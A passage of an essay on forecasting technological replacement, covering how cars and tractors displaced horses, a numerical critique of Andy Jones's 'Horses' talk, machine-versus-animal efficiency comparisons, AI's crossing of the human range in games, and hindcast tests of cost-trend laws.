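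Much of Flink's evidence comes from motoring magazines and people with cars to sell, who had good reason to be enthusiastic. One of them, Albert Pope, was then the country's leading maker of bicycles and cars. He predicted in 1900 that within ten years the large cities would have more cars than they had horses in 1900. This was probably too early. The country had only 458,500 registered motor vehicles in 1910, against about 2.9 million horses off farms in 1900. Even if all those vehicles had been in large cities, Pope would have been right only if fewer than one in six of the non-farm horses had lived there. Still, he was right about the direction and wrong by perhaps a few years.

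Flink says these people judged the car more harshly than the horse, because they expected the car to become much better and cheaper but saw no way to fix what was wrong with horses. In New York City alone, horses left about 2.5 million pounds of manure on the streets every day, and the city had to remove some 15,000 dead horses a year. Motor Age complained in 1903 that a man with $400 to spend was not content with a car as good as a horse and buggy, but wanted one that went four to six times as fast.

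Their forecasts of the consequences were much worse. Many people assumed that cars would end traffic jams and parking problems, since a car took up half the space of a horse-drawn vehicle. Nobody foresaw that exhaust fumes would become a more dangerous pollutant than manure.

So the history of the car is poor evidence that people dismiss new machines because the first ones are bad. Many Americans saw the breakdowns as temporary several years before a cheap, reliable car existed. They had a reason to expect improvement, and that reason was a better guide to the car's future than the quality of the cars on sale.

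### Tractors on wheat farms and corn farms

The 1900 census, which Roberts reproduces in *Appendix IV Number And Value Of Horses*, counted 21.2 million horses in the United States, 87% of them on farms and ranges. Engines took much longer to replace these than the horses that worked on roads.

Steam tractors appeared in about 1870, and paraffin ones in about 1890. Both were heavy and unreliable, and steam tractors sometimes exploded. The first commercial success was Ford's Fordson of 1917, which was small and cheap. By the early 1920s it made up three-quarters of American tractor sales. Yet *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) shows that the Fordson could not replace horses on corn farms "at any price".

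The Fordson was the wrong shape for corn. Farmers plant corn in rows and must drive between them several times a season to kill weeds. The Fordson sat low and its wheels were a fixed distance apart, so it would have destroyed the crop. A 1922 study that Gross cites found that such tractors could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for row crops. The remaining jobs on a corn farm needed four to six horses, and five or six could work the whole farm, so a farmer who bought a tractor would still have had to feed nearly all the horses. In 1922, only about 6% of farms in the six Corn Belt states had a tractor.

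Manufacturers knew there was a large market for a general-purpose tractor, but at the end of the 1910s hardly anyone had any idea how to build one. International Harvester began work on it in 1919. Its executives voted to stop funding the project in 1921, and it survived only because the company's president had set money aside. The result was the Farmall of 1925, which stood high off the ground on wheels that farmers could set to different widths. Rivals copied it within a few years. Of the tractors the four main manufacturers built, 96% were of the old kind between 1917 and 1928, and more than 85% were general-purpose models between 1933 and 1940.

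Gross then checks whether the geography of tractor use changed accordingly. Between 1925 and 1930, for every extra ten percentage points of a county's farmland that were in wheat, tractor adoption rose by about four points more, while the amount of corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed. This is strong evidence, because national changes in wages or prices cannot easily explain why wheat counties led in one decade and corn counties in the next. An earlier version of the paper (Gross 2016) also gives evidence against a rival explanation, that Corn Belt farmers could not get credit. It points out that about 80% of Midwestern farms owned a car before 1930, but only 25% owned a tractor. Farmers were paying cash for the cars, so a lack of credit need not have stopped them from buying tractors.

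A forecaster in 1922 could have been too optimistic or too pessimistic about tractors on corn farms. The rapid rise in Fordson sales was no evidence that tractors would succeed there, because cutting the price would not make the Fordson tall enough to clear the plants. But its failure on corn farms was no reason to think tractors would always fail there. The failure came from an identifiable feature of the design, so it would have been useful to ask whether anyone was working on a different one.

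In 1940, fifteen years after the Farmall came out, there was still only one tractor for every four American farms. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri try to explain why tractors took from 1910 to 1960 to spread. In real terms, a tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, so it looks as if farmers should have bought them at the same rate in both periods. Economists had often concluded that farmers were too slow to adopt tractors, and blamed obstacles such as a shortage of credit.

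Manuelli and Seshadri answer that a 1950 tractor was better than a 1920 one at a similar price, and that farm labour had become more expensive. Their index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages hardly changed until 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

Higher wages can lead a farmer to switch from horses to a tractor even if the tractor has not improved. In a simplified case, suppose that working an acre with horses costs *H* for the animals and takes *h* hours of labour, and that with a tractor it costs *T* for the machine and takes *t* hours. At an hourly wage *w*, the tractor is cheaper when *T* − *H* is less than *w*(*h* − *t*). If the tractor adds a dollar in non-labour costs per acre and saves four hours, it is cheaper once the wage exceeds 25 cents.

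In the full model, farmers choose the cheapest mix of land, labour, horses and tractors each year, with no barriers to switching. Given actual wages and prices, the model reproduces the slow start and later surge in tractor numbers. When Manuelli and Seshadri hold wages at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. When they hold tractor quality at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few throughout the period. The price of horses has little effect on the predictions.

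The fit is less impressive than it looks, because some of the model's parameters were chosen to match the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960. Only the path between those dates tests the model. Gross also objects that an average index of quality hides the difference between wheat and corn. Still, the two accounts are fairly compatible. A redesigned tractor made it possible to replace horses on corn farms, and rising wages during and after the Second World War help to explain why so many farmers then made the switch. The model would have been of limited help to a forecaster in 1920, because it explains the timing using wages that nobody could have known then.

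The 1954 census counted 4.69 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses and mules on farms, according to the farm news outlet Southeast AgNet (2026). Tractors outnumbered the animals by then, nearly forty years after cars had overtaken them in number on the roads. Tractors must have been doing more of the work some time before they outnumbered the animals, since one tractor could replace several of them.

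### Did 90% of American horses disappear in twenty years?

A recent version of the analogy uses horses to argue that steady progress can lead to sudden replacement. In *Horses*, a short talk he posted online on 8 December 2025, Andy Jones says that engines improved by 20% a decade for two hundred years after 1700. That compounds to a factor of about 38. He says the improvement had no noticeable effect on horses for the first 120 of those years. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Jones was one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, and he expects the replacement of people in jobs like that one to take much less than twenty years.

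The 90% figure is wrong for those dates. The counts below come from two tables in the 1959 farm census, *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* and *Horses and Mules*. The US Department of Agriculture now publishes these tables, but the Census Bureau took the censuses.

| Year | Horses on farms (millions) | Mules on farms (millions) | Total (millions) | Fall in total since 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
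| 1920 | 19.8 | 5.4 | 25.2 | – |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 18.9 | 25% |
| 1950 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 70% |
| 1954 | – | – | 4.1 | 84% |
| 1959 | – | – | 3.0 | 88% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number of horses fell by 60%, whether or not mules are counted. Horses off farms cannot make up the difference, since by Nakicenovic's figures only 0.3 million were left in 1930. Jones also says there were 25 million horses in 1920 and 93% of them had gone "not very long after". The 25 million is right if it includes mules, but the fall had not reached 90% even by 1959. So Jones is about right on the size of the collapse but makes it roughly twice as fast as it was. Even the steepest stretch falls short of Jones's claim. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), by a department economist, reports a fall of 46% from 1940 to 1950 and more than 57% from 1950 to 1958, or about 77% over the eighteen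 years.

The fall was also less sudden than a count of living animals suggests, because a horse may work for fifteen years or more after its owner decides not to breed another. The Census Bureau counted 2.5 million colts under two years old in 1920 and only 1.1 million in 1925, a drop of 57%, while the total number of horses fell by 17%. Anyone who looked at the number of colts in 1925 could see that the number of horses would keep falling. The Census Bureau's *1930 Census of Agriculture* included a special study of why work animals were disappearing, at the start of the period in which, by Jones's account, they vanished.

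Jones's account of the earlier years also needs correcting. The number of horses on farms rose from 4.3 million in 1850 to 19.8 million in 1910, during the age of steam. It rose partly because railways created work for horses, which hauled goods and passengers to and from the stations. Better long-distance engines made horses more useful until someone built an engine that could do the local hauling.

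Only the threshold idea in Jones's argument holds up. An engine can improve for decades without replacing any horses at a given job, then replace most of them quickly once it does the work more cheaply. But horses did many jobs, each with its own threshold. Machines replaced them on streetcar routes from the late 1880s, on most roads between about 1910 and 1925, in the wheat fields in the 1920s and in many of the corn fields in the 1930s. The South, where labour was cheap and farmers grew cotton and tobacco on small plots, had as many mules in 1930 as in 1920. Replacement was fairly fast within each job but took about seventy years overall.

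A graph of engine efficiency would not have given those dates either. It could not have shown that weight would matter on a ploughed field or ground clearance in a row of corn.

Jones's evidence about AI concerns one job of this kind. In 2024 Jones and other long-serving staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new employees. The company's AI model, Claude, began to answer some of them that December, and within six months Jones was getting 80% fewer questions. Claude was by then answering 30,000 a month, at what Jones puts at a thousandth of the cost. This is a striking case of a threshold, and the cheap answers also led people to ask far more questions. Jones acknowledges that answering them was only part of the job. Predicting how long the rest will take requires knowing how different the other tasks are, and the history of horses suggests that such differences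 can add decades.

### The machines that lost

The car of 1895 was worse than the horse but later replaced it. This one counterexample is enough to refute the argument that a machine will never replace something because it is currently worse. But we can't use it to estimate how often inferior machines eventually replace better alternatives, because people chose the example after they knew the result.

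Horses were also unusually easy to overtake because they could hardly improve. A mare normally carries one foal at a time, for eleven months, and breeders can't tell how well it works until it has grown for several years. Engineers could try a new design every season. According to Gross, tractors gained a power lift in 1927, a diesel engine in 1931, rubber tyres in 1932 and a better hitch for attaching implements in 1938, when a horse born in 1926 would still have been of working age.

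Petrol cars also had rivals that could improve as they did, and most of those failed. In 1900 American factories built fewer petrol cars than either steam or electric cars. The judges of the Chicago race gave their gold medal to an electric car that had driven only 15 miles of the course, because it did best in their technical tests. They praised its safety, ease of control and lack of noise, vibration and smell. The first cars that Albert Pope showed to reporters, in 1897, were electric too. Steam, electric and petrol cars all had serious faults in the 1890s, so a buyer could not have told from the faults alone which kind would survive. By the 1930s steam and electric cars had almost disappeared from American roads. Steam tractors had been on sale for nearly fifty years by 1917 without threatening to replace the farm horse.

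Someone in 1900 could have correctly predicted that engines of some kind would replace horses and still had a good chance of picking the wrong engine, even with an accurate list of its strengths and weaknesses at the time. Engineers eventually fixed the electric car's main weakness, its heavy batteries and short range, but it took them about a century and a different kind of battery.

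## Machines compared with animals and people

The horse is one example of a biological benchmark, meaning an animal, organ or person whose performance serves as the standard for a machine. If machines had passed nearly all such benchmarks, a forecaster would have some reason to expect AI to pass the human benchmarks it hasn't yet passed. Nobody has counted how many machines have passed. The research group AI Impacts planned a count, but its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* has no results yet. For now there are informal estimates and case studies, and whether the machine or its biological counterpart does better depends heavily on what people choose to measure.

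### Energy and materials

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compared several machines with the organs and organisms that do the same job, based on how much energy or mass each needs for a given level of performance. The machines typically needed 100 to 1,000 times as much, and they cost a further 100 to 10,000 times more to make.

These calculations are rough. For example, a dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which Christiano averages to 170 watts. He guesses that kidneys use half a watt, because they make up about 0.5% of the body's mass, so the machine uses a few hundred times as much power. But kidneys use more energy for their mass than most tissue does, and physiologists usually attribute about 7% of a resting body's energy use to them. That would be nearly 6 of the 80 watts Christiano allows for the whole body, and the machine would then use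 about 30 times as much power as the kidneys.

Solar power is Christiano's one exception, since panels turn a larger share of sunlight into usable energy than leaves do. But panels take far longer to recoup the energy used to make them. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day. A solar installation costs about $1 per watt, so with electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour it needs 20,000 hours of full sun to earn back its price. That takes about 4,000 days, or 8,000 times as long as the water plants take to double. The calculation treats the whole price as energy, including wages and profits, and Christiano thinks this may overstate evolution's advantage by up to a factor of ten.

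The machine leads in only one of the nine comparisons in Christiano's summary, but all nine concern energy or cost. Animals that wasted food starved, while engineers have often had cheap fuel and used it to make machines faster and larger. The comparisons are therefore a reasonable guide to efficiency but a poor guide to whether a machine can do the job at all. Christiano himself found it hard to say what a representative sample would be.

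### Chips and brains

One of the nine lines bears directly on AI, comparing the brain with the V100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2017. Christiano estimates that the chip performs about 50 teraflops (trillion arithmetic operations a second) on 300 watts, and the brain perhaps 1,000 teraflops on 20 watts. By these estimates, the brain performs 50 teraflops per watt and the chip 0.17, so the brain does about 300 times as much computation for the same power.

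Nvidia's Rubin chip narrows the gap a good deal. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* gives it 4,000 teraflops at 16-bit precision, the precision Christiano assumed for the V100. A weaker source, AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, lists a power draw of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts and a speed of 50,000 teraflops on much coarser 4-bit numbers. Christiano was unsure whether to rate the brain at 1,000 teraflops or 100, so the table shows both. The table also includes an ordinary computer processor from 2000, using his figures.

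| Chip | Teraflops per watt | If the brain does 1,000 teraflops | If the brain does 100 teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeron (2000) | 0.000025 | Brain leads 2,000,000 times | Brain leads 200,000 times |
| V100, 16-bit | 0.17 | Brain leads 300 times | Brain leads 30 times |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.7–2.2 | Brain leads 22–29 times | Brain leads 2–3 times |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 22–28 | Brain leads about 2 times | Chip leads 4–6 times |

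The Rubin figures are advertised peaks, whereas Christiano's 50 teraflops is less than half the V100's advertised 125. Reducing Rubin's figures by the same proportion would make its first 16-bit gap roughly 55 to 70 times. The brain's figure is even less certain, because neurons don't do this kind of arithmetic. It is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate them. Forecasters have nevertheless used such estimates to predict when advanced AI will arrive.

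In 2000, the same comparison would have put the brain up to two million times ahead on arithmetic per watt, with no reason to expect that most of the gap would close within a generation. The ratio also didn't determine when machines passed people at particular tasks. Programs overtook the best chess players in about 2006, when the brain was probably still thousands of times ahead.

Christiano's figures for making a brain show an even larger gap. The tissue contains about 2 kilowatt-hours of food energy, while the price of twenty V100s would buy 1.2 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. But a newly grown brain can't do much. Running it at 20 watts for twenty years of learning takes another 3,500 kilowatt-hours, not counting teaching, and nobody can copy the resulting brain the way developers copy a trained model.

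### Flight

The most careful of these comparisons is about flying. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals and nine machines by mass times distance, divided by the energy used. *Flights of wonder*, a post about the study, summarized the result as "Evolution mostly won." The wandering albatross scored 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule and the best machine, a Boeing 747-400, scored 0.39 to 0.83, so the albatross was roughly two to eight times as efficient.

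In October 2022 AI Impacts added one aircraft, the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S, to its comparison. The Zephyr scored 111.7, about 50 times the albatross's average, and AI Impacts changed its conclusion in the engineers' favor.

This reversal rests on an accounting choice. The study did not count the solar energy that the Zephyr collected in flight, just as it did not count what albatrosses and butterflies gain from the wind. Some simple mechanics shows how much that matters. Let *L/D* be a craft's lift-to-drag ratio, which is also the number of metres it can glide forward for each metre it sinks. To carry a mass *m* over a distance *d* in level flight, it must do work equal to *mgd* ÷ (*L/D*), where *g* is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 in metric units. If a fraction *η* of the energy *E* that it uses becomes useful work, then

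*md*/*E* = *η*(*L/D*)/*g*.

Multiplying a score by 9.8 therefore gives *η* times *L/D*. For the 747's average score of 0.61, the product is 6, which fits an *L/D* of about 17 and engines that turn a third of their fuel's energy into useful work. For the Zephyr, the product is about 1,095. Since *η* cannot exceed 1, the plane would need to glide more than a kilometre for each metre it sank to reach that figure. The best gliders manage about 70 metres, so sunlight must have supplied nearly all the Zephyr's energy.

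The albatross's win in 2020 depended on uncounted energy as much as the plane's did in 2022. The bird's average score of 2.2 would require a glide ratio of about 22 if all its food energy became work. Muscle converts only about a quarter of that energy, so the ratio would have to be nearly 90. Real albatrosses have a glide ratio of about 20. An albatross that powered its whole flight with food would score roughly 0.5, slightly below the 747.

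The study's second measure, distance per unit of energy, does not account for mass, so light fliers score better. A monarch butterfly flies 100 to 600 kilometres on a kilojoule, about 200 times as far as the Zephyr. But the butterfly weighs about half a gram, and on the first measure it scores a third as well as a 747.

AI Impacts called all this weak evidence, because it had picked its cases informally and none of the animals or machines had efficient flight as its only purpose. In 2020 it noticed that every score on the first measure fell within two orders of magnitude, and took this as some evidence that more determined efforts would not do much better. The next aircraft it added scored 180 times as high as the 747. Its use of sunlight explains the jump, but the result still shows the risk of inferring a ceiling from eleven cases.

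The older machines in the study show a rough trend toward greater efficiency. The Wright Flyer of 1903 averaged 0.042, about fifty times worse than the albatross and five times worse than the butterfly. The P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter, reached 0.38, better than the butterfly, and the 747-400 of the late 1980s reached 0.61. Aircraft became useful long before any of them matched the albatross's efficiency, because passengers and air forces wanted other things from them.

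Machines are far ahead of animals in weight, speed and power. The study's figures imply that a 747 can weigh up to 395 tonnes in flight, more than 30,000 times as much as an albatross. It cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, at least five times as fast as any animal in level flight. At that weight and speed, with a lift-to-drag ratio of 17, it needs about 57 megawatts of useful power, as much as about 76,000 horses would supply at one horsepower each.

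### Robots that outrun people

Wheeled vehicles have long been faster than animals on roads, but legged machines were poor runners until very recently. Animals could outrun comparable robots in almost all cases, according to CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024), a report on a new review by five researchers. The researchers compared engineered and natural versions of five things a runner needs: power, frame, actuation (motors or muscles), sensing and control. Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots* quotes their finding that the engineered parts were as good or better, with few exceptions. They concluded that animals win because their parts work together better.

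*Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden, 2024) gives some of the exceptions. Without refuelling, metabolism gives a runner about ten times the range of petrol and nearly a hundred times that of batteries, but this advantage disappears if there are charging points along the route. Animals also benefit from sensors spread through the body, but Burden thinks that even if engineers had perfect information about the robot and the ground, they would not know how to use it to build a first-rate runner.

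If the parts are already good enough, as this diagnosis holds, better design could bring large gains without better parts. Large gains came soon afterwards. The first humanoid 100-metre champion needed 21.50 seconds in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025). Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra won a year later in 8.64 seconds, compared with Bolt's human record of 9.58. The winning robot's half-marathon time fell from 2 hours 40 minutes in 2025 to 50 minutes 26 seconds in April 2026, well under the human record of about 57 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026).

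The 2024 reviewers, however, had said that animals lead in agility, range and robustness, and a sprint on a prepared track tests none of these very well. In the semi-final, Tiangong Ultra stopped by hitting a padded barrier and fell over with sparks flying from its waist. After the final, officials put out a fire on one of the robots. Dennis Hong, a roboticist quoted in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), said the harder questions were whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and carry on after a mistake. Krywko's *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* provides better evidence on range. It describes a four-legged robot that finished a marathon in 4 hours 20 minutes on one charge.

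Four-legged robots are also still slower than animals of their own size. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 36-kilogram robot that ran at 10.74 metres a second outdoors. The paper also gives a formula relating top speed to body mass, fitted to 171 mammal species. It predicts about 16.6 metres a second for a 36-kilogram mammal, so the robot reached roughly two-thirds of the typical top speed for its size.

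The design of Tao and colleagues' robot supports the 2024 diagnosis. Robot motors already produce more peak torque and more power for their weight than muscle does. But in a simulated run at 10 metres a second, reversing the swing of a thigh took 2.5 times the torque the motor could supply. Engineers had usually made legs as light as possible, although cheetahs and greyhounds have heavy ones. Tao and colleagues chose the masses and timing so that the movement of the rest of the body supplied much of the missing torque.

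### How long AI took to cross the human range

The human range on a task runs from a beginner's performance to the best human's. Humanoid robots crossed this range in sprinting in about a year, if 21.5 seconds counts as a beginner's time. AI took much longer to cross it in most games.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
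| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 years |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The start date is doubtful because it relies on an unsourced graph. The Internet Chess Club (2025) says programs could beat human beginners by 1967, which would shorten the time taken to cross the human range to 39 years. AI Impacts puts the end date at 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating, rather than 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. One match does not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

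AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures that time from 1956, when a draughts program was shown on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook won the title. Chinook won because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew ill after six draws. The University of Alberta, where researchers built Chinook, says the program was clearly better than every human from 1996. The project solved the game in 2007, proving that perfect play from both sides ends in a draw.

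*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that programs had passed beginners by 1987. In May 2017 AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. That October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, so 2017 is a safe end date for the progress from beginner level to beyond the best human players.

The evidence for the last two rows is weaker. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the start of the crossing on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and the program that beat professionals in 2018 was playing the sequel, StarCraft II. How good that program was depends on whether an AI may give commands faster than a person can. Scientific American reported that critics called the matches unfair at the time.

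AI may seem to have crossed the human range in image classification quickly mainly because that range is so poorly measured. The test was to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level at 81%, the median score of five of its own staff and their friends. It set the top level at 94.9%, the score of the better of two trained annotators. A program that scored 84.7% passed the beginner level in 2012, and one that scored 95.5% passed the top level in 2015. Millions of people have tried to become good at chess, but hardly anyone has practised this task, so the best possible human score may be well above 95%.

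### Jones's chess example

Andy Jones makes the same argument about chess as about horses. Jones says computer chess has improved by 50 Elo points a year since 1985. In 2000, a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, but ten years later would lose 90%.

Elo ratings turn the gap between two players into an expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. If one player is rated *D* points above the other, that player's expected score per game is

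*S* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

For the human to score 90%, *D* must be 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points, and for the human to score 10%, it must be −382. The machine therefore has to gain about 763 points, which takes a little over 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years, the human's score would fall only from 90% to 34%, or from 81% to 19% if the two were evenly matched halfway through. Winning 90% of games outright would require a slightly larger gap, because draws add to the score.

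His rate of improvement is about right. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best program of 1984 a rating of 1631 on a Swedish list. AI Impacts takes ratings of 2902 for 2006 and 3558 for 2020 from the same list, so the average gain was 58 points a year up to 2006 and 47 after it. The dates fit less well. A straight line between the first two ratings puts programs at about 2550 in 2000, roughly level with an ordinary grandmaster. Only a player as strong as Kasparov would still have expected to score nearly 90% against them then, and that player's expected score would not have fallen to 10% until about 2013. Human players can be placed on the machines' scale only approximately, but the error is too small to make the ten years correct.

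Jones is right that steady progress can look sudden to the people being overtaken. The table shows a human's expected score against a program that gains 50 points a year.

| Year | Human's lead in points | Human's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 99% |
| 4 | 600 | 97% |
| 8 | 400 | 91% |
| 12 | 200 | 76% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | −200 | 24% |
| 24 | −400 | 9% |
| 28 | −600 | 3% |
| 32 | −800 | 1% |

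The human's score hardly changes for the first eight years, then falls sharply over the next sixteen, although the program is improving no faster than before. The score follows the same S-curve that Nakicenovic fitted to cars and horses. A gain of fifty points a year multiplies the program's odds of winning by about 1.33 each year, which happens to be close to the yearly growth in cars per horse.

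The effect is stronger in a contest with a single winner. In a 25-game match with no draws, the program would win 36% of single games when it is 100 points behind, but would have less than a 10% chance of winning the match. Four years later, when it is 100 points ahead, its chance of winning the match would be over 90%.

But it looks sudden only from one player's position. The highest human rating, 2882, is 2,082 points above a beginner's 800, or about 42 years of progress at Jones's rate. Weak players had been losing to computers for decades before grandmasters did, so a grandmaster who looked at those results had plenty of warning.

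### Which contests people hold

The slow crossings of the human range surprised people who expected that range to be narrow. Scott Alexander's earlier essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, begins with an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argued that the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee is vast, while an ordinary person and Einstein have nearly identical brains, so an AI that takes a decade to get from mouse to chimpanzee might get from ordinary person to Einstein in a day.

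Alexander had thought Go supported this. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. He changed his mind after seeing Katja Grace's records, which covered a longer period and showed Go programs improving gradually for decades before that leap.

One explanation Alexander considers is that brains are so badly suited to chess that most people use only a small part of their capacity on it. But driving uses abilities that evolution did prepare people for, and in 2017 driverless cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. Another explanation is jaggedness, since a machine's strengths and weaknesses within a task may average out to near human level. Alexander finds it odd, though, that the average would fall within the human range so often.

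A reader of his essay answered in a comment that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. Machines went through the human range in arithmetic so fast that there is little to record, and leaving out such tasks makes crossings look slower than they usually are. The list is also biased the other way, because a task gets a crossing time only once AI has finished crossing, which leaves out the slowest ones. With only five cases, we can't tell which bias is larger.

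It is also unclear how far the game results apply to general-purpose AI. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) expected general AI to take some time to cross the human range too, since it would combine many skills that each cross it at different times. But she also gave a reason it might be faster. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of their hardware, while a very rough calculation from human brain sizes gives 300 points per doubling. At 300 points, seven doublings would cover the whole human range in chess, compared with 35 to 69 at the programs' rate. She acknowledges that every step in the brain calculation is open to doubt.

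A commenter on Grace's post argued that a chess master differs from a beginner in training as well as talent, so the gap between them overstates how much people differ in general ability. The relevant range of human ability may be much narrower for a model that learns many subjects at once. AI's quick improvement from a D to an A on Caplan's exam fits this, though the exam covered only one undergraduate course.

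Living things still outperform machines on some tasks that nobody has turned into a contest. Yudkowsky points out in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that engineers cannot build anything the size of a butterfly that copies itself. Burden's favourite example is a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures. With the few hundred that remain, it flies, finds a host and infects it. The wasp proves that a controller this small can do these tasks, so no law of nature rules it out. Its existence does not show how to build one, and Burden says he would struggle to balance a pendulum with 400 neurons.

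## How well past trends have predicted later progress

Comparisons with animals and people rarely indicate when progress will happen, so forecasters usually date it by extending a trend. Researchers can test this method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data that existed at some past date, then scoring it against what happened. The largest hindcasts use the cost of technologies, because cost records go back decades and a 10% fall is comparable across products as different as polythene and transistors.

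### Two laws of falling cost

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, it says that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. If the cost today is *p*₀ and the rate of decline is *r*, the cost after *t* years is

*p* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*).

An *r* of 0.10 means a fall of just under 10% a year.

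Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, for aeroplanes, that cost depends on how many a manufacturer has already made. If *x* is the total number ever produced and the first one cost *p*₁, then

*p* = *p*₁*x*^(−*w*).

Each doubling of *x* cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is 20% if *w* is 0.32. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) note in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that the cost of Ford's Model T followed this law quite well.

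Under Moore's law, progress comes with time, whatever anyone does, while under Wright's law it comes from production and stops if production stops. The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice. If total production grows at a steady rate *g*, then *t* = ln(*x*/*x*₀)/*g*, where *x*₀ is today's total. Substituting this into the first formula gives the second, with *w* = *r*/*g*. For example, if total production of solar panels doubles every three years while their cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year, both laws describe a technology that gets 26% cheaper with each doubling. Their forecasts differ only if the growth rate of production changes. Wright's law therefore predicts that a trend sustained by rising investment will slow if the investment levels off.

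In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas of this kind on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For each year in a record, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they removed it from the comparison, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence that a formula can forecast.

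Wright's law also had an advantage because it forecasts cost at a given level of production, which a real forecaster would first have to predict. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) later tested both laws in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and found that the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. In Nagy and colleagues' data, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

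Using data up to 2009, they projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grew from a factor of two after eleven years to a factor of about five after twenty-one.

### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a formula for these errors and tested it on 53 technologies. They model the natural logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

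*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ − *r* + *n*ₜ.

In the random-walk model, the cost falls at a constant rate each year, and a random shock pushes it up or down. If the standard deviation of the shocks, called the volatility, is 0.15, a typical year misses the trend by about 15%. In this model, a bad year shifts every later cost. The more usual method fits a straight line to the data and assumes the cost will return to it, so a bad year has no lasting effect. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

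A forecaster who has *m* past yearly changes takes their average as an estimate of *r* and projects it *τ* years ahead. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and over *τ* years they add up to a variance of *K*²*τ*. The estimate of *r* is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats that mistake for *τ* years, which adds *K*²*τ*²/*m*. The variance of the error in log cost is therefore

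*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The expected error from having the wrong trend equals the expected error from future shocks when the forecast horizon, *τ*, is as long as the data record, *m*. Someone with ten years of data who forecasts more than ten years ahead should therefore expect more error from having the wrong trend than from future shocks.

If *K* = 0.15 and *m* = 10, the variance five years ahead is 0.0225 × 7.5, or about 0.17. Its square root is 0.41, and e^0.41 is about 1.5, so the true cost will be within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast about two times in three. Twenty years ahead, the factor for the same odds is 3.2. The table compares these errors with a projected improvement of 10% a year (*r* = 0.10), starting from a cost of 100.

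| Years ahead | Projected cost | Typical error factor | Typical range | Chance that cost has not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1.2 | 77–106 | 26% |
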